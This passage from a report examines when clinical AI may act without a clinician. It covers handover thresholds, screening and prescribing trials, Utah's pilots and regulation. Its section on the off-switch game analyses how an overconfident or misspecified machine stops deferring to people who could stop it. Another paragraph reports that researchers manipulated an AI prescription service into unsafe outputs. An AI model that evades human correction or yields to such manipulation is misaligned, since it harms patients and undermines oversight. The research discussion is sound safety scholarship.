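At the second hospital, only 80 of the 200 positive patients have the disease. The model receives the same markers and returns the same sets, which are now correct for 88% of patients overall but wrong for 60% of those who test positive. The guarantee no longer holds because high scores are more common at this hospital, so a new patient's score is not equally likely to fall at any rank among the old scores. Kompa and colleagues mention an extension by Barber and colleagues for populations that differ in their findings,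 P(X), but it assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, and here P(Y|X) has changed.

Using diagnosed patients from the second hospital to set the limit would restore the guarantee. Their scores would raise the limit to 0.8, so every positive patient's set would contain both answers and the system would hand over all 200. The system would then make no errors on its own, but this depends on someone collecting diagnoses at that hospital first.

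### Handover in breast screening

Breast screening suits this approach because most mammograms are normal and many programmes have two radiologists read each one. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used records from eight German screening sites to simulate a system with two thresholds. The system labelled low-scoring mammograms normal and high-scoring ones suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist, who did not see its score.

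The researchers tested the system at two sites that had supplied no training data, on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. They chose the thresholds on other data, using one target for the share of cancers the system should not clear as normal and another for the share of normal examinations it should not flag. The table shows three of the settings.

| Who decided | Cancers detected | Normal examinations correctly identified | Examinations the system could clear |
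|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| The system alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, targets of 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, targets of 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, targets of 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The system did worse than a radiologist when it had to decide every case, but with the middle setting the two together beat the radiologist alone on both measures. The system's confidence was informative enough to identify cases it read better than the radiologist.

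The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not show how the system would handle cancers that both original readers had missed. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

A high confidence score does not show that the system is better than the clinician on that case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a program that learns when to use an existing model's answer and when to defer to clinicians. It needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, but no access to the model's internals. CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score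 and defers where the clinicians did better, with adjustable weights for missed disease and false alarms.

In a test on the records of 25,856 British women, CoDoC either used the model's answer or passed the mammogram to the usual two readers. It found about as many cancers as having two readers for every woman, and it reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The improvement is encouraging, but the test was also a simulation on old records.

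For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using five commercial models that were all more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the models but could not improve the best two. To find out whether a better rule existed, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases and defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then it could barely improve those two models. Their low confidence did not identify cases on which the radiologists did better, so no rule based on confidence alone could have helped much.

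Dvijotham and colleagues also applied the British mammography model at an American centre, where it was less accurate. CoDoC again outperformed both the model and the radiologists, but only after learning from diagnosed cases at the new centre. The researchers report a benefit with as few as 40 local cases.

### Trials with screened women

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested partial autonomy in a trial of 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the usual way. In a parallel process, an AI system labelled low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists read only the rest, with the system's support. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the system labelled 19,917 examinations normal without a human reading them in that process.

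A summary from France's Institut national du cancer reports that the AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, so it failed to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than standard reading on recalls. Standard reading found 198 cancers and recalled 4.8% of women, so these figures imply about 30 more cancers and 220 more recalls with the AI strategy. About one in seven of the extra recalls therefore found a cancer, roughly the same proportion as under standard reading.

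The extra cancers must have been found in the 36% of examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because the system called all the others normal. The trial shows that the whole strategy found more cancers, but the system could still have missed some in the examinations it cleared. A hospital deciding whether to let a system clear mammograms alone should ask how many cancers were in that group.

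The larger MASAI trial, in Sweden, used AI more cautiously. The system scored mammograms from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, while two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Among 105,934 women, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds) than the group with standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse than standard reading, so the 12% is weaker evidence that it was better.

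ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that the number of readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a mammogram with an overconfident score got one reading instead of two, whereas in the other trial it got none.

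### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

A handover rule can make a system more accurate overall and less accurate for some patients. Suppose it serves 900 patients from a group that is common in its training data and 100 from a group that is rare:

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 690 | 35 |
| Confident and wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Unsure and right | 130 | 40 |
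| Unsure and wrong | 70 | 10 |
| Accuracy if the system decides every case | 91% | 75% |
| Accuracy if it decides only confident cases | 99% | 70% |

When the system abstains on cases it is unsure about, overall accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 89.5% to 96.7%, but the accuracy gap between the common and rare groups grows from 16 to 29 percentage points. The system is mostly unsure about the cases it gets wrong in the common group, but it is confident in most of its wrong answers in the rare group, so abstaining there removes more right answers than wrong ones.

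A shortcut could produce this pattern. If a network has learned to detect collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, it may confidently miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. A stricter confidence threshold would then remove some difficult cases from the treated group but leave the most dangerous errors among untreated patients. Lowering the permitted error rate would not solve the problem unless someone measured that rate in each group.

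The mammography studies show that the gap need not widen. When Leibig and colleagues combined the system with a radiologist, they found no significant fall in cancer detection in any subgroup they examined, although the system alone did worse in several. In the British data, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. It learned to do this from the scores and diagnoses, without information about age. CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy for these women but did not do better than the radiologist.

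These checks covered characteristics such as age, breast density and tumour size, so they cannot rule out a gap between groups that nobody recorded. The system may also hand over one group's cases more often, as in the table, where it passes on half of the rare group and 22% of the common one. If clinicians are short of time, that group's patients may wait longer, and their care will depend more on how well clinicians decide after a handover.

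### Delegated autonomy

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue that confidence should be only one of several grounds for letting a system act. They propose sending each case down one of three routes. The AI system decides alone, the clinician decides without seeing a prediction, or the clinician decides with the system's prediction and the reasons for it. A team of developers and clinicians would choose the criteria by considering six factors:

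- the type of task, including exactly which inputs and patients the system covers
- the clinical context, such as the patient's history and other test results
- the criticality of the decision, meaning how much each possible output would affect the patient's care
- the system's confidence score
- known failure modes of the system
- known failure modes of clinicians

Their main example is COBIx, a program that examines microscope images of bowel tissue from adults. About 30% to 40% of such samples are normal. A quality check would first send blurred images, folded tissue and samples from other parts of the gut to a pathologist. The program sorts the remaining images into one normal category and four abnormal ones. It could report some high-confidence normal results on its own, but a pathologist would review any abnormal result, even a high-confidence one, because it might mean cancer.

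The threshold rule can already account for how critical a result is. If an error is given a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. But a threshold of 0.2% is useful only if the system can distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance, and Jia and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Requiring a clinician for every critical result avoids relying on that distinction.

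Handover rules can also use context and known failure modes, which the confidence score may not reflect. A prostate cancer program, for example, missed some unusual forms of the disease, including tumours altered by hormone treatment. A hospital could send all patients who had received that treatment to a pathologist, however confident the program was. In the pneumonia example, a similar rule could have sent every patient with asthma to a doctor.

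Somebody would have had to know about the asthma problem to write that rule. The proposal is a good way to use what clinicians and developers have learned about a system, but it offers no protection against a failure that nobody has found. Jia and colleagues describe how COBIx could use the criteria but do not show that patients would do better. They also say that a hospital should review the criteria whenever developers update the system, since an update can remove old failures and introduce new ones.

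### Learners that ask for help

The rules so far apply to models that have finished training. Some AI safety research instead studies systems that keep learning and can get help from a person when they are uncertain what to do. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 possible diagnostic rules, one of which is always right. Like the method of Balcan and colleagues, it acts only when all the rules that fit the earlier cases give the same diagnosis. Otherwise it refers the case to a clinician. Each of the clinician's answers eliminates at least one rule, so the system refers at most 999 cases and never makes an error.

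Learning theorists call this "knows what it knows" learning. It would help with some shortcuts, because the system would ask a clinician about the first patient for whom a rule based on the lungs and one based on marks on the X-ray gave different answers. But the guarantee holds only if the right rule is on the list and every clinician's answer is correct, and hospitals can rarely be sure of either.

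*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* considers systems that may make irreparable errors. Many learning methods work by trying different actions and observing the results, which is unacceptable if an action could kill the patient. Plaut, who wrote the paper, gives the example of two unfamiliar actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. A system that learns only by trial and error cannot distinguish them before trying one. It needs a mentor who can show it what to do, or some other source of information.

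Plaut and colleagues prove that asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations can be enough. Let T be the number of decisions. Their algorithm guarantees that:

(number of questions) / T → 0 and (mentor's total reward − system's total reward) / T → 0

The system therefore does nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking for help less and less often. If the number of questions were the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the system would ask 100 times in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 times in a million.

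The main assumption is "local generalization", meaning that what the system learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as they become less similar. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic. This matters in medicine because two pneumonia patients could match on 45 of the 46 findings and differ only in a history of asthma, yet need very different care. If the algorithm counted them as similar, the system could treat them alike without asking.

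Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard it can be for a system to recognise when to ask for help. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it to the right-hand wall, which it had learned to use as a shortcut for finding the coin. The researchers then let the system hand control to a mentor and compared several ways of deciding when it should do so.

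Two simple methods did best. In one, the system asked for help when its confidence in its next action was low. In the other, it asked at random at each step, so a request became more likely the longer a level took. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations, including one based on disagreement between several models, did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the detectors were designed for. The random method also benefited because running to the wall did no harm in the game, whereas in a hospital the harm might come before the system asked for help.

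Sometimes no mentor is available, and the system can only act or stop. In another experiment, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the instructions may have worked partly by making the models think about safety, whether or not they quit. Stopping is less clearly safe in medicine, because a patient with sepsis can die if nobody acts.

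### What asking is worth in the off-switch game

The rules above specify when a system should ask. A system that chose its actions by their expected value might need its own reason to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines a well-known attempt to provide one, the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the game, a machine can take an action, do nothing, or propose the action to a person, who may approve or reject it. The machine's objective is the best result for the person, but it does not know U, the action's value to them. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

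If the person approves exactly those actions that are not harmful, proposing the action is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the machine's uncertainty. Without asking, the best the machine can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. Asking is therefore worth:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The benefit to a machine of letting a person stop it is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks its action might help or might harm, so uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer.

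Suppose a treatment has a 0.9 probability of a benefit of 10 and a 0.1 probability of a harm of 50. Giving it without asking yields 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If a clinician blocks it whenever it would do harm, the average is 9, so asking adds 5. When acting looks better than doing nothing, as it does here, the value of asking is the probability of harm times its size, 0.1 × 50. The machine should ask if this value exceeds the loss from asking, which is the same threshold rule as before.

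If flawed training data lead the model to put the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01, it will calculate an average gain of 9.4 from acting alone and 9.9 from consulting someone. Consulting then appears to add only 0.5, so if it carries a penalty of 1, the model will act alone. Its actual gain will average 4 per patient, when consulting would have gained 8 after the penalty. The same flawed data make its treatment decision unsafe and stop it from consulting anyone about that decision.

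A model whose records contained no harmful cases might assign harm a probability of zero, and it would then calculate no benefit from asking. This is an example of model misspecification, in which the machine's assumptions omit or distort something important. Neth cites Carey (2018) and Milli and colleagues (2017) for the objection that misspecification can make a machine stop deferring. The objection is especially serious because the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe when designers had failed to specify the right goal.

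One of Neth's own objections is that a machine may not value information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but it assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too demanding for many real problems, and a machine that allows for its own mistakes can have reason to refuse free information.

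His other objection is that people send misleading signals. Suppose the clinician gives the wrong answer with probability ε, approving a harmful treatment or rejecting a helpful one. In the treatment example, proposing the treatment is then worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 50 × ε = 9 − 14ε

Deferring is better than acting alone, which is worth 4, as long as ε, the model's estimate of how often clinicians are wrong, is below about 36%. For the model with flawed data, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.4ε and acting alone is worth 9.4, so it will stop deferring once ε exceeds about 4.8%, even if asking carries no penalty. In Neth's example of a personal assistant booking a hotel, the limit is around 1.2%.

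One reply is that a machine should not always defer to people who make mistakes. Neth accepts this for a machine with reasonable beliefs, but its designers would have to know that its beliefs were reasonable, and the game was supposed to make that unnecessary. He also distinguishes deferring from listening. Under Good's assumptions, a machine that could hear the clinician's answer and then choose its own action would never have a reason to avoid asking if asking had no downside, but it might ignore the answer.

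Neth grants that existing AI systems may not choose actions the way the game assumes. Most of the clinical systems described so far do not calculate the value of asking, because their developers fix the threshold for handing over. The same error can still enter through the system's estimate of the chance of harm. If the possible harm is 50 times as bad as the burden of a review, the threshold is a 2% chance of harm. The flawed model estimates a 1% chance and acts, although the true chance is 10%.

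## Where clinical AI may act without a clinician, and on what conditions

Regulators have so far let clinical AI act alone only on narrow tasks. They usually set the limits in advance, with a list of permitted patients, drugs or images, but some systems must also identify which cases to hand over to a clinician.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels of autonomy and uses drug dosing as its medical example. The group includes developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis program.

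| Level | What the system may do | Example | Who decides and is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because there is no AI | Standard care | Clinician |
| 1 | Suggest a decision | Clinicians can look at a recommended dose | Clinician |
| 2 | Act under constant oversight | The system changes doses while doctors continually check | Clinician |
| 3 | Act without constant oversight, with a person on call | The system changes doses and alerts a doctor when it is very uncertain | AI |
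| 4 | Act with nobody on call | The system changes doses with no human backup | AI |

Self-assessment becomes essential at level 3, where the system has to recognise cases it cannot handle and ask for help. At level 2, a clinician watches for those cases. Festor and colleagues consider level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and doubt that it would ever be desirable in medicine. They add that a level means little without the task, since a self-driving car can be as autonomous as a robot lawnmower but more dangerous. *Defining autonomy in medical AI* also proposes levels based on risk, to guide regulation and testing.

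The scale has two gaps. It makes the AI responsible at levels 3 and 4, but nobody can sue a program or take away its licence, so a company or a doctor has to answer for its mistakes. It also has no clear place for a doctor who reads every prescription a week after the pharmacy receives it. That doctor can find errors and correct later prescriptions, but the AI still made the original decision autonomously.

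### Eye screening with IDx-DR

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy that is worse than mild. Staff at a primary care practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months.

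The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA's announcement excluded pregnant patients, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. It also excluded people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision or floaters, people with certain other eye diseases, and anyone who had previously had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

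The system checks the quality of the photographs before it gives a result. If they are not clear enough, the operator retakes them, first widening the pupils with drops if necessary.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people at ten practices and analysed the results of 819. The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both figures exceeded the minimums set in advance (85% and 82.5%). The system could use the photographs of about 96% of participants. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 had the disease and in practice would have waited a year for another test.

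A fixed scope and an outside test are the main limits on this system. The quality check is a form of self-assessment, but it covers only the photograph. A program cannot be expected to tell from a retinal photograph whether a patient is pregnant or has had floaters, so staff have to ask.

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore. The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

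### Normal chest X-rays with ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes final reports on chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal. In 2022 it received a CE mark for autonomous use, which allows Oxipit to sell it in the European Union. The system searches for 75 kinds of abnormality and leaves the X-ray to a radiologist unless it is highly confident that all of them are absent. It never diagnoses a disease alone. Oxipit introduces it in stages. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

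Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on old X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Expert readers judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink would have passed 1,090 of these to a radiologist and reported the other ten as normal, including one with a critical finding. The radiologists who originally read the X-rays had identified only 72% of the abnormal ones.

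ChestLink missed so little because it was very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved the radiologists from writing about 8% of their reports.

ChestLink's scope is also fixed, but it depends more on its own confidence estimates than IDx-DR does, because they determine which X-rays no radiologist will see. The Danish test is good evidence that these estimates were reliable at four hospitals, but it would be weaker evidence for a hospital with different scanners or patients, since a network that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong.

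### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. One exemption covers Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The state and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs for which Doctronic's AI system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

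The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health.

It must transfer the case to a doctor if:

- the request falls outside clinical guidelines
- the information conflicts, for example because Surescripts shows a different dose
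- the patient may have a complication caused by the drug
- the case is more complex than a set threshold allows.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Unlike comparing two doses, recognising a complex case from a conversation takes a great deal of judgement, and the agreement does not define the threshold.

The agreement also reduces review by doctors in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors would approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every renewal afterwards, so the AI would begin acting autonomously in this phase. From then on, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

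### What the renewal system cannot see

The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which the Office issued in May, explains what the chatbot misses if it has only Surescripts and the patient's answers. A full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. One of the Office's examples is a patient on an antidepressant whom another doctor has since diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in such patients. If the patient does not mention the diagnosis, the request looks routine and no conflict prompts a transfer.

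The Office considered requiring access to health records, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline both. The Office argued that pharmacists and online doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict rule would shut out many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. But it also accepted that missing information matters most when treating long-term conditions, as Doctronic does. The argument about access is reasonable, but the recommendation leaves the system to judge which cases are unsuitable without some of the facts that make them unsuitable.

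The Office relied mainly on the drug list to reduce this risk. It said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, which is hard to reconcile with its proposal to require blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. It also proposed stricter rules for blood thinners. Before each renewal, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, planned procedures and any new drugs that interact with the blood thinner. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. This rule works even if the system is wrongly confident, as long as the patient answers correctly.

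### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service had started. It also argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, because a patient's health and other medications change.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it did not answer the board's concern about later renewals that no doctor would assess in advance.

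### Had the system acted alone?

Reports disagree on whether, and when, doctors stopped approving each renewal in advance. According to a paper by the legal scholar Sara Gerke and two colleagues, as described in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the system acts without human oversight after the first 250 renewals. The original plan ended advance approval at about that point, but doctors would still have reviewed the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the fact, and then a monthly sample. Other reports show that doctors were still approving every renewal in advance in mid-2026.

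About three months after the launch, the Office wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In July 2026, the AP reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, also describes a doctor approving every renewal.

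By late November, the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gave a stricter condition for leaving the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the Office has to approve the change. The state had also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. According to the page, the pilot's term ends in October 2026, and the Office decides on any extension.

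Counting by group makes the test more representative. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the first 250 prescriptions would have included only about five for blood thinners. Even 250 per group is a small sample for detecting rare harms. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

### How good was its judgement?

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases, the system required more information, such as a blood test. According to Origo, doctors thought this caution was justified 69% of the time.

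For every 1,000 requests, the system would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and the first doctor would not accept about 65 of them. The system would hold back the other 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The 65 disputed renewals matter more for safety, because in the second phase they would go to the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

Many of these disagreements may have been harmless. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The State of Utah reported in slides for the medical board that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

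These results came from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians objected in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. The objection is sound because, if the reviewing doctors saw only the patient's answers and the Surescripts record, they would also have missed the unmentioned bipolar disorder, and the case would have counted as an agreement.

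A chatbot's judgement can also fail when someone manipulates it. Hashem Zikry, a doctor who works for a medical AI company, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that researchers had got an AI prescription service to triple an opioid dose and label methamphetamine as safe. The Utah Office says an outside security test of Doctronic found possible weaknesses, but fixed blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. These blocks are useful because they don't depend on the chatbot recognising the manipulation.

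Doctronic's autonomy is therefore limited in all three ways: by a fixed list of drugs, by an outside test before each reduction in review, and by the system's own judgement about when to call a doctor. That judgement would matter much more if doctors stopped approving each renewal in advance.

### Acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system can start treatment for acne. The patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the system scores how severe the acne is and chooses from eight approved topical drugs.

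The review phases resemble Doctronic's but involve fewer patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the medical board chose a doctor to oversee them.

| Review by doctors | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
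| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients in the original agreement | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A sample | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

The Office's published conditions require two doctors to independently approve each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and must block every case that it should. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall short if the Office measured agreement in the same way. A severe adverse event would return every prescription to advance review.

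Nolla must block or transfer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is too severe. These fixed rules work only if their inputs are accurate. The system applies the severity rule to its own score, with a limit of 3.5, so if it scores a severe case at 3, the rule will not stop the prescription. The risk is modest, since the likely side effects are dry or irritated skin, but a patient with severe acne could lose time on a treatment that is too weak.

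Other Utah pilots follow the same pattern. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion Health that covers only renewals of psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more, in which August AI renews prescriptions for stable adults and Expect Fitness plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. In the first phase of each pilot, licensed professionals review the system's decisions before they take effect. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that state officials also plan to use outside evaluators in the expanded programme.

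Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, and the company must have malpractice insurance or cover claims itself. These requirements fill the gap in the levels of autonomy that made the AI responsible. The Office had earlier told Doctronic to remove a statement in its terms of service that the company could not be held liable for malpractice.

### American law

A state exemption does not change federal law, which generally classifies software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device regulated by the FDA. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, updated in January 2026, explains an exemption for software that advises health professionals. The exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and the software does not analyse medical images. IDx-DR does not qualify, because it analyses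 images and acts without a clinician. Zikry points out that no comparable exemption exists for AI that deals directly with patients.

The 2022 version of the guidance recommended that such software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data, which is a modest form of self-assessment. But the recommendation applied to software whose advice a clinician would check.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025, covers the whole life of an AI device. It recommends that developers describe their training and test data, show that the data represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after release. These recommendations directly address whether the data are representative, but they rely on developers to do the checking and are not legally binding.

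It is unclear how these rules apply to Doctronic. The company regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and in July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Gerke argues that federal law also requires a licensed practitioner to authorise a refill, and that a licensed practitioner, in the plain meaning of the term, is a human.

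A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill does not specify which drugs the system could prescribe or whether a doctor would have to review its decisions. It also does not require the system to assess itself. David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee. A 2023 version never left committee.

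### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the places and groups of people the system is meant for. Developers must examine the data for bias, state what they assume the data measure, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the law.

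These duties cover much of what a reliable prediction requires, including labels that measure what they are meant to measure. But they fall on developers, who can use a census or an expert's knowledge that the system may not have. Article 10 does not specifically require a test for hidden confounding.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the article does not require a clinician to review every case. It also does not require the system to recognise unsuitable cases, though a developer could include this feature to help the people overseeing it.

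The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic makes self-assessment a condition of acting alone, because it requires the system to recognise complex or conflicting cases and hand them over to a clinician. The FDA's guidance, H.R. 238 and these two articles set no such condition.

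## Should autonomy depend on self-assessment? The arguments on each side

Utah requires a prescribing system to recognise difficult cases and pass them to a doctor. The reasoning behind that requirement applies to any clinical AI that acts alone, and it has four steps:

1. If the training data are a poor guide to a patient, a system that acts alone may harm that patient.
2. When no clinician reviews the case, only the system can detect the problem before it acts.
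3. Systems can assess themselves well enough to prevent much of this harm.
4. A system should therefore act alone only where it can recognise its own failures.

The case of the pneumonia patients with asthma shows that the danger is real. The claims about who can detect a problem, and how well, are more doubtful. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because a system that hands over more cases will delay or deny care to some patients it would have treated correctly.

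### The argument applied to prescribing

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that prescribe drugs. A clinician can reject a bad recommendation from software that only gives advice, but no clinician takes part in the original decision when the software prescribes, so the system's confidence alone determines whether anyone reviews the case.

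They conclude that a prescribing system must do at least three things. It must have calibrated confidence and hand over any case where that confidence falls below a threshold. It must tell the clinician whether its uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. It must also record how it reached each decision, so that others can audit it and assign responsibility.

The kind of uncertainty matters because clinicians tend to follow a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong (automation bias). LaRocco and colleagues would have the system show the patient's records without a recommendation if the patient is unlike those in the training data, and list the options if several drugs are reasonable. They would also hold the developer mainly responsible for harm that results from epistemic uncertainty. A clinician who made a close choice would bear more of the responsibility for it.

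LaRocco and colleagues say that a system with these features would be more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous agent. That is true if it hands over most cases. But if it were confident about 95% of cases, its prescriptions in those cases would still take effect without review.

### A survey of 136 prescribers

To test support for these features, LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe. They recruited through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents worked for a single university-associated hospital system. Three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

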